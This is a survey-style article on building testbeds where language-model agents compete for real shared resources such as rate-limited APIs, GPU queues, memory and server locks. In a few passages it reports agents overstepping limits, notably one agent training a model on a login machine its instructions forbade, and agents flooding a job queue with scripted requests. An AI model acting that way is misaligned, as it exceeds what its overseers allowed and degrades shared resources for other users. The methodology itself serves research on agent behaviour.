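# Testbeds in which language-model agents compete for real shared resources

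## What makes competition for a resource real

A testbed for resource competition is an experimental setup in which several AI agents need the same limited resource, such as places on a server or hours on a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs), and a researcher records which agents get it and how much work the group finishes. The resource may exist only in the text the agents read, or it may be a working machine.

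Competition for a resource is real when the resource has a limit that holds whether or not anyone has told the agents about it. For example, twelve agents might each have a folder of documents to translate and have to use the same translation server, which accepts six requests a minute. If a seventh request arrives within that minute, the server returns an error and the agent that sent it gets no translation. In a simulated version of this experiment, there is no server. The researcher writes in each agent's prompt that a server admits six requests a round and asks whether the agent will send a request now or wait, and the agent answers in text. If nine agents choose to send, a short program picks six winners at random and records a loss for the other three.

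Most published experiments follow the first version. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) called for studies of how well multi-agent tests and simulations match real deployments. The difference between these two groups of twelve is a small, tractable part of that problem.

### Agents, harnesses and load

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, break this cycle into planning, acting and observing, and do not count a system without it as an agent. The harness is the software around the model that turns its output into actions and feeds the results back as input.

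A harness may retry a failed request without passing the failure on to the model, which complicates the study of contention. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of software that switches requests to a second model provider when the first one fails, shows how much traffic such retries can create. During a test with Google's Gemini as the second provider, the switching software crashed and lost access to it. The paper explains that a hundred requests might arrive at once at a provider that allows fifteen a minute. The provider accepts a few and rejects the rest with error 429, "Too Many Requests". Each rejected thread then sleeps for exactly two seconds, so they all retry together and the quota cannot recover. Adding random variation to the waiting times fixed the problem. No language model decided to send these retries, so a researcher who counted requests at the server and attributed them to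 the agents' strategy would have been wrong.

A shared resource is anything whose use by one agent leaves less for the others, at least for a while. Its capacity is how much of it the system can serve in a given time, and the load ratio is total demand divided by capacity. Twelve requests for six places give a load ratio of 2. When the ratio is above 1, at least one agent must wait or go without. Crossing that threshold can sharply increase failures. In *HiveMind* (2026), agents used a mock model-provider server with a rate limit (a cap on requests in a given time). Five simultaneous agents all finished, but when ten or more ran without coordination, 72% to 100% failed. Those agents were scripts that gave up at the first error they could not recover from, so the figures reflect the server and the retry rules, not how a language model would behave.

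*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) argues that the ratio of capacity to population alone determines whether more sophisticated agents help or harm the group, and that a designer can know this ratio before releasing any agent. That is plausible when every agent wants exactly one unit, but harder to defend when agents decide how much to use.

The clearest case is *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten agents six days to train a language model each on one cluster of 64 GPUs. Each agent could hold up to 16 GPUs at a time, so if all ten had used their maximum at once, they would have needed 160, a load ratio (demand divided by supply) of 2.5. Over the whole run, the ratio was about 1.09, since each agent had a budget of 1,000 GPU-hours and the cluster could supply 9,216. The agents actually used 6,905 GPU-hours, about three quarters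 of that supply, yet Huang and colleagues still list queues among the things that took up much of the agents' time. So a load ratio means little without the period it covers, and in this kind of testbed nobody knows the actual ratio until the run is over.

### Described, sandboxed and live contention

In described contention, agents choose from a menu in text, a program uses a formula to decide who is served, and no real resource is used up. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) is purely of this kind. At each time step, every agent decides whether to request one unit of a resource with a fixed number of units, such as energy from an imaginary battery. Too many requests overload the system, and too few waste capacity.

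Described contention can be much more elaborate and still be only described. A simulator may have servers that fail and recover, status reports that lag behind events, and jobs that carry over from one round to the next until a deadline kills them. This changing state makes for a richer game, but a "completed job" in such a simulator is only an altered entry in a record, with no file converted and no processor time used to run the job.

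In sandboxed contention, the agents use a real resource whose limits the experimenter sets and which no outsider shares. The competition for GPUs in RSI Arena is of this kind. Its ten agents submitted jobs through Slurm, a standard scheduler for computing clusters, and waited in queues. Half of each agent's 16 GPUs were preemptible, meaning the scheduler could take them back mid-job. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine and could reach the GPUs only through a platform that charged every GPU-hour to the agent's budget and stopped jobs that broke the rules.

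In live contention, the agents compete for a real resource, such as a public web service or a university cluster on an ordinary working day, that also serves people or systems outside the experiment. Outside traffic affects the results in ways the experimenter may not see, and the agents' traffic can slow the service for those people and systems.

Described and sandboxed contention can look alike, because a simulator and a rate limiter are both programs that count requests and refuse some of them. But the limiter counts calls that an agent or its harness actually made, as they arrive, while the simulator counts only declared choices. A refusal from the limiter also withholds something the agent needed for its next step. A mock server like HiveMind's is a borderline case. It does no useful work behind the limiter, so the contention for places is real but the resource is a dummy, and it seems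 right to say so when reporting results.

### What changes when the resource is real

Agents competing for a real resource have a wider range of possible actions than agents in a described game. A described game offers a list, often as short as "server A, server B, wait". The agents in RSI Arena could run commands on their own machine and on the cluster, read and write files, wait for jobs and check their remaining budget. Such tools let an agent split a job into smaller ones, do something else while the queue is long, or write a program that keeps repeating its request, as agents did in a job-queue test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The designer doesn't have to think of these moves in advance, whereas a described game can reveal only misbehaviour its author had already imagined, or something that maps onto it.

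When agents compete for a real resource, the scheduler, the operating system or the network produces the outcome, so nobody has to specify it. In a simulation, the outcome can come from a formula instead. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, five agents offering image, text, video, code and voice services request compute from one server, and a ratio computed each round represents the system's remaining efficiency. The ratio is 1 while total requests stay within capacity and falls as they exceed it.

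The usual formulas omit some effects of competition for a real resource. For example, a request can be served slowly, and an agent can mistake the delay for information. *TideSand* (2026) deals with agents that run experiments and act on the measurements, such as an agent that times several candidate programs and keeps the fastest correct one. If other agents are using the same processor cores at that moment, the timing is off, and the agent may keep the wrong program without ever receiving an error. *TideSand* compared strict reservation of processor and memory with a policy that promised more than the machine had, and found that final benchmark rewards moved in both directions on the same tasks. Contention changed what the agents took to be true, and a rule that subtracts points for overload cannot reproduce that effect.

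Competition for a real resource also depends on timing. Games that are only described to the agents mostly run in rounds, where the program waits for every agent to choose and then gives them all the result together, so a slow model loses nothing. A real server may accept the sixth request to arrive and refuse the seventh, so an agent that thinks for longer can lose its place. Feedback also comes at uneven intervals. A refusal takes a fraction of a second, but a queued request may wait for hours. By then the harness may have compressed the agent's earlier context into a summary, as the one in RSI Arena did whenever the context filled up.

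Rounds also make agents act at the same time. When twelve agents must all choose in round three, they collide because of the design. When agents act in clock time instead, they may drift apart by accident, or a fixed two-second retry may keep their attempts synchronized, so researchers can observe whether they collide.

### Real resources and real stakes

"Real" here refers to the causal link between the resource and the agent's work. In the twelve-agent experiment, when the real server refuses a request, the agent has no translation and cannot begin the next step, so its task fails. Experimental economists use "real" to mean that the subject has something at stake. They pay their human subjects because they think people reveal little about their preferences when nothing depends on the answer. That meaning does not fit this experiment, because a language model earns no money in either version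 and would be no better off if it did.

The alternative is to state the stakes in the prompt, which researchers have tried with inconsistent results. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) ran 23 models twenty times on each of eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort. Offering money for correct answers, without actually paying it, had no detectable effect on performance. Some tasks left no room for improvement (every model could add three numbers), but average accuracy on small Sudoku puzzles was only 25%. A cap of 2,048 output tokens may have limited how much harder a model could try.

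*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that deleting the payment scheme from the prompt lowered a GPT model's score for consistent choice by only 0.004, but that enlarging the hypothetical stakes up to a thousandfold made the choices of another model, Qwen, substantially less consistent. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that changing the units of the payoffs, which had no consequence for anyone, shifted one model's rate of cooperation by 0.636, and that the rates of the five models tested often shifted in opposite directions. Human subjects respond only modestly to much larger changes in real money.

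Naming a computing resource in the prompt does not make competition for it real. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tells models that the tokens they win in a gamble will determine how many extra GPU cores the recipient gets for future tasks. The cores are only a described stake, and no rival agents are trying to get them. In RSI Arena, by contrast, an agent that could not get GPUs had no trained model to submit, whatever its prompt had led it to expect. Money can also be a real resource without being a reward. Each agent in RSI Arena had $300 of credit for its own model calls, and its session ended when the credit ran out.

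None of this settles whether agents behave differently when the resource is real. It only fixes what the comparison is between.

### Crowding and the price of anarchy

A small example introduces the last two terms, using numbers from the two-server experiments in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Nine jobs remain and there is time for one more attempt. The larger server can take six jobs and the smaller one two. Each job goes to one server, and a server that receives too many requests accepts a random selection up to its capacity. The load ratio is 9/8, so at least one job must fail.

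| Jobs sent to larger / smaller server | Jobs finished | Could a job improve its own chances by switching? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 / 0 | 6 | Yes: from 6 in 9 to certainty |
| 8 / 1 | 7 | Yes: from 6 in 8 to certainty |
| 7 / 2 | 8 | No |
| 6 / 3 | 8 | Yes: from 2 in 3 to 6 in 7 |
| 5 / 4 | 7 | Yes: from 2 in 4 to certainty |

Crowding happens when many agents make the same choice at the same time, overloading one option and leaving another idle. The top row shows the extreme case, in which three jobs fail, one unavoidably and two because the smaller server was idle.

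The price of anarchy measures how much worse a group does at its worst equilibrium than under the best joint plan. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. The 9/0 row is not an equilibrium, since any one job could have moved to the empty server and been sure of success. The ratio of eight to six, about 1.33, is therefore a loss from crowding and not a price of anarchy. The 7/2 split is an equilibrium and finishes all eight jobs, so among equilibria in which every agent makes a definite choice, the price of anarchy is 1, meaning the group loses nothing when each agent acts for itself.

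The trouble is that 7/2 requires two particular agents to go to the smaller server, and agents that cannot talk to each other have no way of settling which two. Suppose instead that each picks the larger server with probability *p*. The expected number of finished jobs is

$$E = \sum_{m=0}^{9} \binom{9}{m} p^m (1-p)^{9-m}\,[\min(m,6) + \min(9-m,2)]$$

where *m* is the number that happen to choose the larger server. This peaks at 7.40 jobs, when *p* is about 0.74. But at that value an agent does slightly better by favouring the larger server, and the agents reach equilibrium only at about 0.81, where either server offers the same chance and the group expects to finish 7.29 jobs. Once random choice is allowed, then, the price of anarchy is at least 8/7.29, or about 1.10.

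Crowding and self-interest call for different remedies. If nine agents all choose the larger server, each hurts its own chances as well as the group's. Making them less selfish would not obviously help, because they would still need a way to choose differently from one another. Crowding is also easier to measure on a real machine, where a researcher can count idle places and finished jobs directly. Measuring the effect of self-interest with the price of anarchy requires a list of everything each agent could have done instead, which is available when agents choose from a menu but not when they use a command line.

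## Choosing the resource the agents will share

Agents can compete for almost any limited resource on a computer. The choice of resource determines what happens to an agent that loses. Its next command may run slowly or return an error, or the operating system may shut down the program the agent runs in. The table compares six candidates.

| Resource | What is scarce | What a losing agent sees | Who pays | Setting the limit |
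|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate-limited model API | Requests and tokens per minute | Error 429, or nothing if the harness retries | The account holder, for every token, including those of agents that later fail | Easy with a limiter of one's own in front of the provider |
| GPU time on a scheduled cluster | GPU-hours | A job that stays pending or stops midway | The cluster's owner, and any outsiders who wait longer | Needs an administrator |
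| Memory and processor time on one host | Gigabytes and cores | A command that dies (memory) or slows down (processor) | The experimenter, for one machine | Easy, through the operating system |
| Bandwidth on a link | Bytes per second | A slow transfer, perhaps a time-out | The link's owner | Easy on a private link |
| Places in a job queue | Jobs that can run or wait at once | A pending job, or a rejected one | Whoever runs the queue | Easy, often a single number |
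| Exclusive control of one server | The right to change it, one agent at a time | A message that another agent holds the lock | The waiting agents, in time | Fixed at one; only the length of a turn can vary |

Most of the evidence on these resources comes from engineers who wanted to prevent contention between agents, so it is more about failures than about how agents treat their rivals.

### Shared resources and private budgets

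Some benchmarks that appear to test competition limit a resource that is not rival, meaning that one agent's use of it takes nothing from the others. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes USACOArena, where coding agents each get twelve programming problems and a fixed number of credits to spend on local tests, hints and tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The agents appear on one leaderboard, but each spends only its own credits. In one contest, cutting the budget to 10 million credits lowered the score of Google's Gemini-2.5-pro from 13.2 to 8.3, while a budget of 40 million left it at about 13. These scores measure how well an agent works within a tight budget, regardless of which other agents take part.

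Zhou and colleagues also ran teams of Codex agents (OpenAI's coding agent), with each team sharing one budget. A team that ran as many workers as possible in parallel used much of its budget on messages between them and scored 3, while a more careful team scored 8. What one worker used left less for the others, but they all shared the same score, so none could gain at another's expense and the result is about coordination within a team.

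*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses "shared budget" in yet another sense, for a single allowance of tokens or actions that one model divides among six problems. No second agent draws on it. Wang and colleagues compared each model's score with that of the best division of the allowance, worked out afterwards from that model's results on single problems. The best division scored higher in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other.

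Neither benchmark tests contention, but both give researchers a reason to run each agent alone first, with the amount of the resource it could expect in the group. An agent that wastes a private allowance will probably waste its share of a common one too, and without the solo run a researcher might blame its rivals for the waste.

### Access to a model

Many people run several agents on one account with a model provider, so access to the model is an obvious resource to study. *HiveMind*, a program that sits between agents and the provider and paces their requests, was built in response to a case in which 11 coding agents shared one API key, the credential that identifies an account. Three agents died when connections were reset or the server returned error 502, which signals a fault between servers, while the other eight worked normally. The provider could have served all 11 one after another,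 and the *HiveMind* paper says that starting them five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

Their later tests did not check that claim against a commercial provider. The seven main scenarios were the mock-server runs described earlier, with 5 to 50 agents. One scenario replayed the original incident, and 8 of the 11 agents failed without HiveMind, compared with 3 in the real event, so the mock was much harsher than the service it imitated. With HiveMind, 2 of the 11 failed in one set of runs and none in another. Agents that failed without it used about 1,000 to 12,000 tokens per scenario, all wasted. The developers' cost estimates imply a total of roughly 44,000 tokens for one pass through all seven scenarios.

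The remaining tests used two model servers on a local machine, with ten agents taking three turns each. Every agent finished, with or without HiveMind, because these servers queued excess requests instead of refusing them. Queuing can still cause long delays. *Agentix* (2026), a system for serving models to agents, was motivated by the finding that programs making many model calls spend long periods waiting behind other requests. So the same resource can produce errors with one server and delays with another.

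The number of refused requests is a poor measure of lost work. In a Stanford course project, *DAG-Aware Request Scheduling for LLM Agent Workloads Under External Rate Limits*, Yalcinkaya, Henriksson and De sent real requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano from 30 concurrent sessions of 11 calls each, through their own rate limiter. The sessions followed a fixed script, so no model decided when to send a request. At 20 requests a minute, the 330 calls needed about sixteen minutes. When each session retried on its own, waiting longer after each refusal, there were 1,798 refused attempts, compared with about 300 when a central queue sent the requests. Finishing times differed much less. When sessions started at regular intervals, the average was 745 seconds with separate retries and 729 with a first-come, first-served queue. When sessions started in bursts, separate retries were faster, at 601 seconds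 against 648.

Their set-up is a good template for a testbed because the experimenter sets the limit and a real model handles the requests. But the limit has to be well below what the provider will serve. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) distinguishes dedicated capacity, reserved capacity with guaranteed throughput, and a standard tier whose throughput varies with load. On the standard tier, some of the contention can be for the provider's real capacity, whatever the limiter does.

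### When thinking uses up the contested resource

If agents compete for access to the model they run on, their reasoning uses up the resource they are competing for, which makes it hard to study how reasoning affects competition. For example, suppose eight agents share a limit of 40,000 tokens a minute and each makes one call a minute. At 2,000 tokens a call, they use 16,000 tokens a minute, a load ratio of 0.4, and none of them has to wait. When the researcher lets them reason for longer, each call takes 8,000 tokens and demand rises to 64,000 tokens a minute, a load ratio of 1.6. If the agents then behave worse, the cause could be the longer reasoning or the shortage it created.

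The researcher could raise the limit to 160,000 tokens to bring the load ratio back to 0.4, but the two groups would then have different capacities. In a mixed group, no limit solves the problem, because the agent that reasons for longer takes more of the resource whatever its intentions. Researchers therefore cannot use token counts to distinguish a greedy agent from a careful one.

When an agent's call to its model is refused, the agent cannot reason about the refusal, because only the harness is still running. The harness decides whether to retry or give up. The agent can react only after a later call succeeds, and only if the harness then reports the failure. Retry rules can therefore decide the outcome. In another run of HiveMind's 11-agent scenario, 7 agents failed when only automatic retries were turned off, while none failed with the full system.

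A partial remedy is to limit requests and leave tokens plentiful. One setting in the Stanford project allowed 20 requests and 200,000 tokens a minute, so a long answer used no more of the scarce quota than a short one. Agents may still pack more work into each request, which would change how much a request is worth.

It seems cleaner to give the agents their own uncontested supply of model calls and have them compete for something else. That could be a second model they use as a tool, such as the translation server in the earlier example. RSI Arena did something similar with its separate credit for model calls. A researcher who wants to know what happens when many agents share one API key does need to have them compete for their own model, but should then report longer reasoning and heavier use as a single combined effect.

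### GPU time and places in a queue

When agents compete for GPUs, the loser usually waits. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes one agent that designed and trained models on a shared computing cluster that limited it to two GPUs per job. Queue times varied widely and were often the longest part of an experiment. The agent ended its turn after submitting each job, so it used no tokens while waiting. Scarce GPUs delayed its work without reducing its ability to think, so the effects of competition are easier to interpret when agents share GPU time than when they share model access.

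On a public cluster, other users share the burden of the agents' activity. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, measured use of a Harvard research cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. People who ran coding agents were 19.5% of the observed users but submitted 55.8% of the jobs and used 42.7% of the GPU-hours. Agents cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for humans, often to change something and resubmit. They also queried the scheduler 3.18 times per job, compared with 1.87 for humans, sometimes repeatedly until the job finished.

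The study observed live contention and did not run an experiment. Agents and people share accounts, so Zheng and colleagues had to use the program that started each command to infer whether an agent or a person had issued it. They also acknowledge that people who use agents may differ from those who don't. The figures show how much load agents put on a cluster, but not whether an agent would hold back if it knew someone else was waiting.

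A testbed on such a cluster therefore needs a reserved section. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which agents borrow idle GPUs from a company's production clusters. When production needs the GPUs back, the agents' jobs can stop, but the agents keep running and keep their files and experiment history. They can therefore respond to losing a GPU, which a study of competition requires.

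The agents must also request the resource themselves. In *AlphaLab* (2026), language models propose experiments and write code, but a Python program submits the jobs and gives each freed GPU to the highest-priority task. This is a sensible way to run a cluster, but it means the agents never compete for the GPUs.

A program that handles only two jobs at a time creates the same kind of waiting as scarce GPUs do, and it runs cheaply on any computer. Agents then compete for places in the queue, and an agent that splits its work into ten small jobs can hold ten places. Agents might well do this, since about a third of their jobs on the Harvard cluster finished within a minute, compared with 9.3% of humans' jobs. The designer therefore has to decide whether to cap the number of places each agent can hold. A cap stops agents from winning by splitting jobs, but it also settles in advance much of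 what they would have competed over.

### Memory and processor time on one host

A single computer is the cheapest place to create contention, though the results can be hard to interpret. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 144 coding tasks, each in its own container, an isolated compartment that shares the machine's operating system. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 for 33 tasks and GLM-4.7-Flash for 111. They needed little processor time, averaging 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. Memory was the bottleneck. Each agent's memory use peaked at 2 to 4 gigabytes, so a machine with 128 gigabytes has room for 32 to 64 agents, which would keep its processors less than 36% busy.

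An agent's software needs about 185 megabytes of memory all the time, and commands such as test runs add bursts that last a second or two. In the most extreme task, memory use averaged 264 megabytes but briefly reached 4,060, or 15.4 times the average. A host with 4 gigabytes could hold fifteen such agents at their average use but barely one at its peak. Two agents collide if their bursts overlap, and neither can plan for that.

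These were measurements of demand, since the agents ran without memory limits. *AgentCgroup*, a February 2026 web post by eunomia-dev, describes a small contention test from the same project. Three recorded patterns of memory use, replayed at 50 times normal speed, needed about 1,233 megabytes but had only 1,100. The operating system killed one of the three processes. When the test used the project's memory controller, which slows processes down before memory runs out, all three finished. The test evaluated only the controller, because replayed memory use does not adapt when memory is short.

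*ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on a host with 4 gigabytes of memory. The test used 75 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, and left out 14 others that the model could not complete within the time limit. When all the tasks ran at once without scheduling, 64 succeeded and the run took 3,392 seconds. When each task reserved its peak memory in advance, all 75 succeeded, but the run took 6,837 seconds. ToolSched's scheduler, which delays individual commands until enough memory is free, also completed all 75 and took 3,254 seconds. The paper does not yet include statistics from repeated runs, so small differences, such as the one between 3,254 and 3,392 seconds, may be noise.

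Zou and colleagues call memory a hard resource, because a command that does not get enough of it fails. They call processor time and disk access soft resources, because a shortage only slows commands down. An agent whose command fails for lack of memory may not be able to tell what went wrong. It does not normally know that agents exist in other containers, and one of those agents may have used too much memory. They warn that the agent may retry repeatedly and make the shortage worse.

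An agent that does not know it has rivals cannot be considerate or ruthless towards them, so the experiment becomes a test of how well the agent diagnoses a puzzling error. A simple solution is to give agents a command that lists the running containers and the memory each one uses. The researcher can then compare agents that have the command with agents that don't.

Zou and colleagues also argue that an agent cannot distinguish a delayed command from a slow one, so a scheduler can make the agent wait without affecting its decisions. This is true for most file and software tasks, but not when the agent is timing something, as the earlier *TideSand* example showed.

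### Bandwidth and exclusive control

Bandwidth is easy to limit, because the operating system can cap the speed of a private link between the agents and a file server. Transfers slow down but requests don't fail, and an agent may conclude that the server is at fault. TCP, the usual internet protocol for file transfers, divides a busy link roughly equally among connections rather than among users. If five agents share a link of 100 megabits a second and open one connection each, they each get about 20. If one of them opens six connections, it gets about 60 and the others get about 10 each. An agent can do this without breaking any stated rule, and many download tools open several connections by default, so the researcher has to check whether the agent chose to do it.

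With exclusive control of a server, by contrast, the conflict is completely visible. Only one agent at a time may restart the server or change its settings, and the others get a message that someone else holds the lock. The message can name the holder, which makes this a good choice for studying whether agents negotiate, wait or break the lock. Capacity is always one, so the researcher varies the load by changing the number of agents and how long each needs the server. If six agents each need it for 15 minutes within the same hour, the load ratio is 1.5. The lock should expire after a set time, or an agent that crashes while holding it will block the others and appear selfish.

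### A checklist

Whichever resource a researcher chooses, a few short trial runs can answer these questions before the main experiment.

1. Is the resource rival? Make one agent use far more than it needs and see whether the others get less. A private budget fails this check, and so does a cloud service that adds capacity as demand grows.

2. Does the limit bind at the planned load? Measure what each agent uses when it runs alone, add the amounts up, and compare the total with capacity over the period that matters. The Stanford project also tested 200 sessions at OpenAI's own limits of 5,000 requests and 2 million tokens a minute. The sessions made only 2,200 calls in total, so the request limit could not have mattered, though the token limit could.

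3. Does the task need the resource? An agent that gets none of it should fail or do clearly worse. Look for ways around the limit as well. The agent in the architecture study once trained a model on the cluster's login machine, where its instructions prohibited training. Its researchers then added a script that blocked such commands.

4. Does the testbed meter everything that can run out? In the HiveMind incident, the developers' diagnosis was that connections ran out, so a log of requests and tokens alone would have missed the cause. On the Harvard cluster, agents' constant questions put load on the scheduler as well as on the GPUs. A shared API needs counts of requests, tokens, open connections and money.

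5. Does the agent find out that it has lost? Read the text, if any, that reaches the model after a refusal.

6. Can the limit change while everything else stays the same? *R³-Bench* offers a useful method for this. Wang and colleagues first measured how much each model used without a budget, then set its limit at 20% or 80% of that amount. A testbed can set capacity as a fraction of the agents' combined solo use in the same way, so that a group of heavy users and a group of light users face the same degree of scarcity.

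## Setting capacity, timing, feedback and measures

The simplest limiter to build, and a common one, is the token bucket. The bucket holds up to *b* tokens and gains *r* new ones each second until it is full. Each admitted request takes out one token, and the limiter refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. (These tokens are permits, not tokens of text.) The bucket contains at most *b* tokens at the start of any period and gains at most *rt* over the next *t* seconds, so in that time the limiter can admit at most

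$$b + rt$$

requests. The refill rate *r* therefore sets the long-run capacity, and the size *b* sets the largest burst.

Suppose twelve agents each want to make ten calls a minute to a server with a limit of 60 calls a minute. They want 120 calls a minute and can have 60, so the load ratio is 2. The limit sets the refill rate at one token a second but doesn't determine the bucket size *b*. If the bucket holds 60 tokens and starts full, the limiter can admit all 120 calls in the first minute. The shortage begins only in the second minute, so a one-minute experiment would show no competition. If the bucket holds one token, the limiter can admit at most 61 calls in the first minute, and the shortage begins almost at once.

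Commercial limits leave the burst size vague. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that the company's API uses a token bucket and that a limit of 60 requests a minute might be enforced as one request a second. The API also applies a "ramp limit" to how fast an organization's token use can grow, so a sudden increase can cause refusals even when usage is below the ordinary limit. Starting twelve agents at once could trigger the ramp limit. An organization can set lower limits for one of its workspaces, which gives a researcher a real cap without any programming, but these settings control only rates. Researchers who build their own limiter can control both rate and burst size.

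Changing *r* is a better way to vary scarcity than adding agents, because a larger group may also find it harder to coordinate. With the same twelve agents, refill rates of four, two and one tokens a second give load ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2. The run at 0.5 shows what the agents do when no agent needs to wait.

### What refused agents do next

If every agent always has a call waiting and retries once a second, the limiter receives 720 attempts a minute, admits 60 and rejects 660. Retrying doesn't add capacity, so each agent still averages five calls a minute.

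But it can decide who gets those calls. Suppose the limiter opens one place at the start of every second, and each agent's attempts land at the same point within each second. Whenever several agents have calls waiting, the one whose attempt comes earliest gets the place. An agent that never has to wait makes a call every six seconds, so the six earliest agents fill all 60 places and the other six never get through. This can happen even if all twelve agents run the same model with the same prompt and differ only by a fraction of a second in their starting times.

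The usual remedy is for each agent to wait longer after each refusal, for example one second, then two, then four. An agent that fails five times in a row then makes six attempts in 31 seconds, rather than the 32 attempts it would make by retrying every second. But longer waits can make things worse if the agents stay synchronized. Suppose twelve agents each send one call at the same moment to a bucket that holds one token. The limiter admits one call, and the other eleven agents retry together after one second, when it admits another. The remaining ten retry two seconds later, the remaining nine four seconds after that, and so on, with one call admitted each time. The last agent succeeds after 2,047 seconds, or about 34 minutes, compared with 11 seconds if the agents had retried every second.

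Adding a random delay helps only if the delay can be roughly as long as the server takes to serve the whole group, which is about twelve seconds in this example. The retry rule in *HiveMind* adds at most one base delay, so a base of one second would spread the eleven refused agents over a single second, in which only one new place opens. A larger bucket also helps, because places that nobody uses while the agents wait remain available.

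The researcher must also decide whether a refused request uses up part of the limit. In a plain token bucket it does not. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, unsuccessful requests count towards the company's per-minute limits, so constant retrying can prolong the problem. In an extreme case, a limiter counts every attempt made in the past minute and admits a request only when the count is below 60. Twelve agents retrying every second reach 60 after five seconds. Their retries then keep the count above the limit, and nobody gets through until the agents slow down. One agent that retries constantly can therefore harm the whole group, whereas in a plain token bucket it mostly takes places from others.

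Automatic retries can also multiply. OpenAI notes that its official client libraries retry rate-limit errors. If a library makes three attempts and the harness calls the library three times, one decision by the agent produces nine requests at the server. Researchers studying the agents' own persistence should turn off the automatic retries or log them separately.

### Deciding while the resource changes

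Models need seconds to decide, while a link or a queue can change in milliseconds. *HiveMind* puts the usual response time of a model API at 0.5 to 5 seconds. On a network link, feedback takes one round trip, the time for a packet to reach the other end and a reply to come back. If the round trip is 40 milliseconds, a model that spends two seconds on a decision acts on information that is 50 round trips old. Slower resources cause the same problem, because other agents may take a free place while one is still deciding.

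Fast agents therefore have an advantage that may have nothing to do with better judgment. *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, a 2025 paper on decisions under time pressure, describes a trade-off in which larger models generally give better answers but take longer, so they may act on outdated observations. If a small model wins more places than a large one in a testbed, it may only have answered sooner, so that result alone isn't enough to call it more competitive.

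Playing in rounds removes the advantage of faster agents. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls an environment "synchronous" if it does not change while the model reasons, and notes that reasoning models are conventionally trained in such environments. Models trained this way may have had little practice at acting against a clock. Designers can still include stale information when agents play in rounds. In the experiments by Ezaki and colleagues, for instance, agents read a capacity report that was always two rounds old. All agents' information is then equally out of date, whereas in clock time the slowest agent has the oldest information.

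A real server runs in clock time and keeps changing while agents think, but a simulator does this only if its designer builds it in. *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark in which models play multiplayer action-shooter games, runs the game and each agent in separate threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. Each agent takes the newest observation, reasons about it and stores its next action. The game moves forward at a fixed interval and reads whatever action each agent has stored, even if the agent is still thinking about the latest events, so a slow agent does not delay the game or the other agents.

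A researcher can separate the effects of speed and judgment by running the same task with different timing. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) did this with games that ran in real time, paused during each response, or ran faster than normal, and found that faster responses alone were not enough for good play. A testbed could pause the refilling of the bucket until every agent has answered, which amounts to playing in rounds, and then repeat the run without pauses. These games are not contests over a shared resource, so they support the method more than any prediction about how agents competing for one would behave.

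Agents that can run code can get around their slowness by leaving a script running. In the job-queue test mentioned earlier, Anthropic found that agents with no other way to coordinate used scripts that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, about 20,500 requests per accepted job.

In the twelve-agent example, an agent gains by running a retry script if the others don't, but the gain disappears if they all do. Suppose one agent's script tries 30 times a second and the other eleven agents retry once a second, at random moments. Whenever the script has a call waiting, it makes 30 of every 41 attempts and gets about three places in four. It gets practically all ten calls a minute its agent wants, and the other agents share the remaining 50, or about 4.5 each. If all twelve agents run the script, each is back to an average of five calls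 a minute, and the limiter receives up to 21,600 attempts a minute.

A request count means something different in each of these designs. When agents act in rounds, each request is one decision. When they act in clock time, a request may be a decision or an automatic retry. If they run scripts, one decision can cause thousands of requests. The log should therefore record when an agent starts or stops a script, which process sent each request, and whether the script kept running after the agent finished its task. The researcher also has to stop every script before the next run starts.

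### What the agents learn about the shortage

The amount of information in a refusal affects what an agent could reasonably do next. There are five main options.

| Feedback | What an agent can infer | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Bare error | This call failed | Whether waiting will help, and whether rivals exist |
| Error with a wait time | Waiting should help, and for how long | How many others will return at the same moment |
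| Queue length | Roughly how long the wait will be | Who will join or leave the queue in the meantime |
| Others' usage | That rivals exist and how much they take | Why they need it |
| A channel to talk | What rivals say they need and plan to do | Whether they will keep to it |

A bare error is the most ambiguous feedback. Error 429 from a model provider can mean that requests are arriving too fast, that the account has run out of credit or that it has reached a spending limit. Waiting a few seconds solves only the first problem. On Anthropic's API, the error for reaching the monthly spending cap doesn't include a wait time, and retries fail until access resumes, which may be next month. An agent that keeps retrying after this error has probably misread it, but a researcher who sees only the number of attempts might think the agent is greedy.

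Including a wait time in each refusal tells agents when to retry, but it can cause crowding. If the limiter gives eleven refused agents the same five-second wait and all obey, they return together. Giving each agent a different time would avoid this, but those times would work as reservations, and the agents would have little left to compete for.

An agent can detect rivals from a count of remaining requests. Anthropic includes such a count with its responses, and its limits apply to a whole organization. Suppose an agent makes two calls and sees the count fall from 60 to 38. Other users must have made at least 20 calls in the meantime, and possibly more, because the allowance was also refilling. The agent could work this out even if its prompt never mentioned anyone else. Researchers who want agents to be unaware of each other therefore have to remove the count from the responses.

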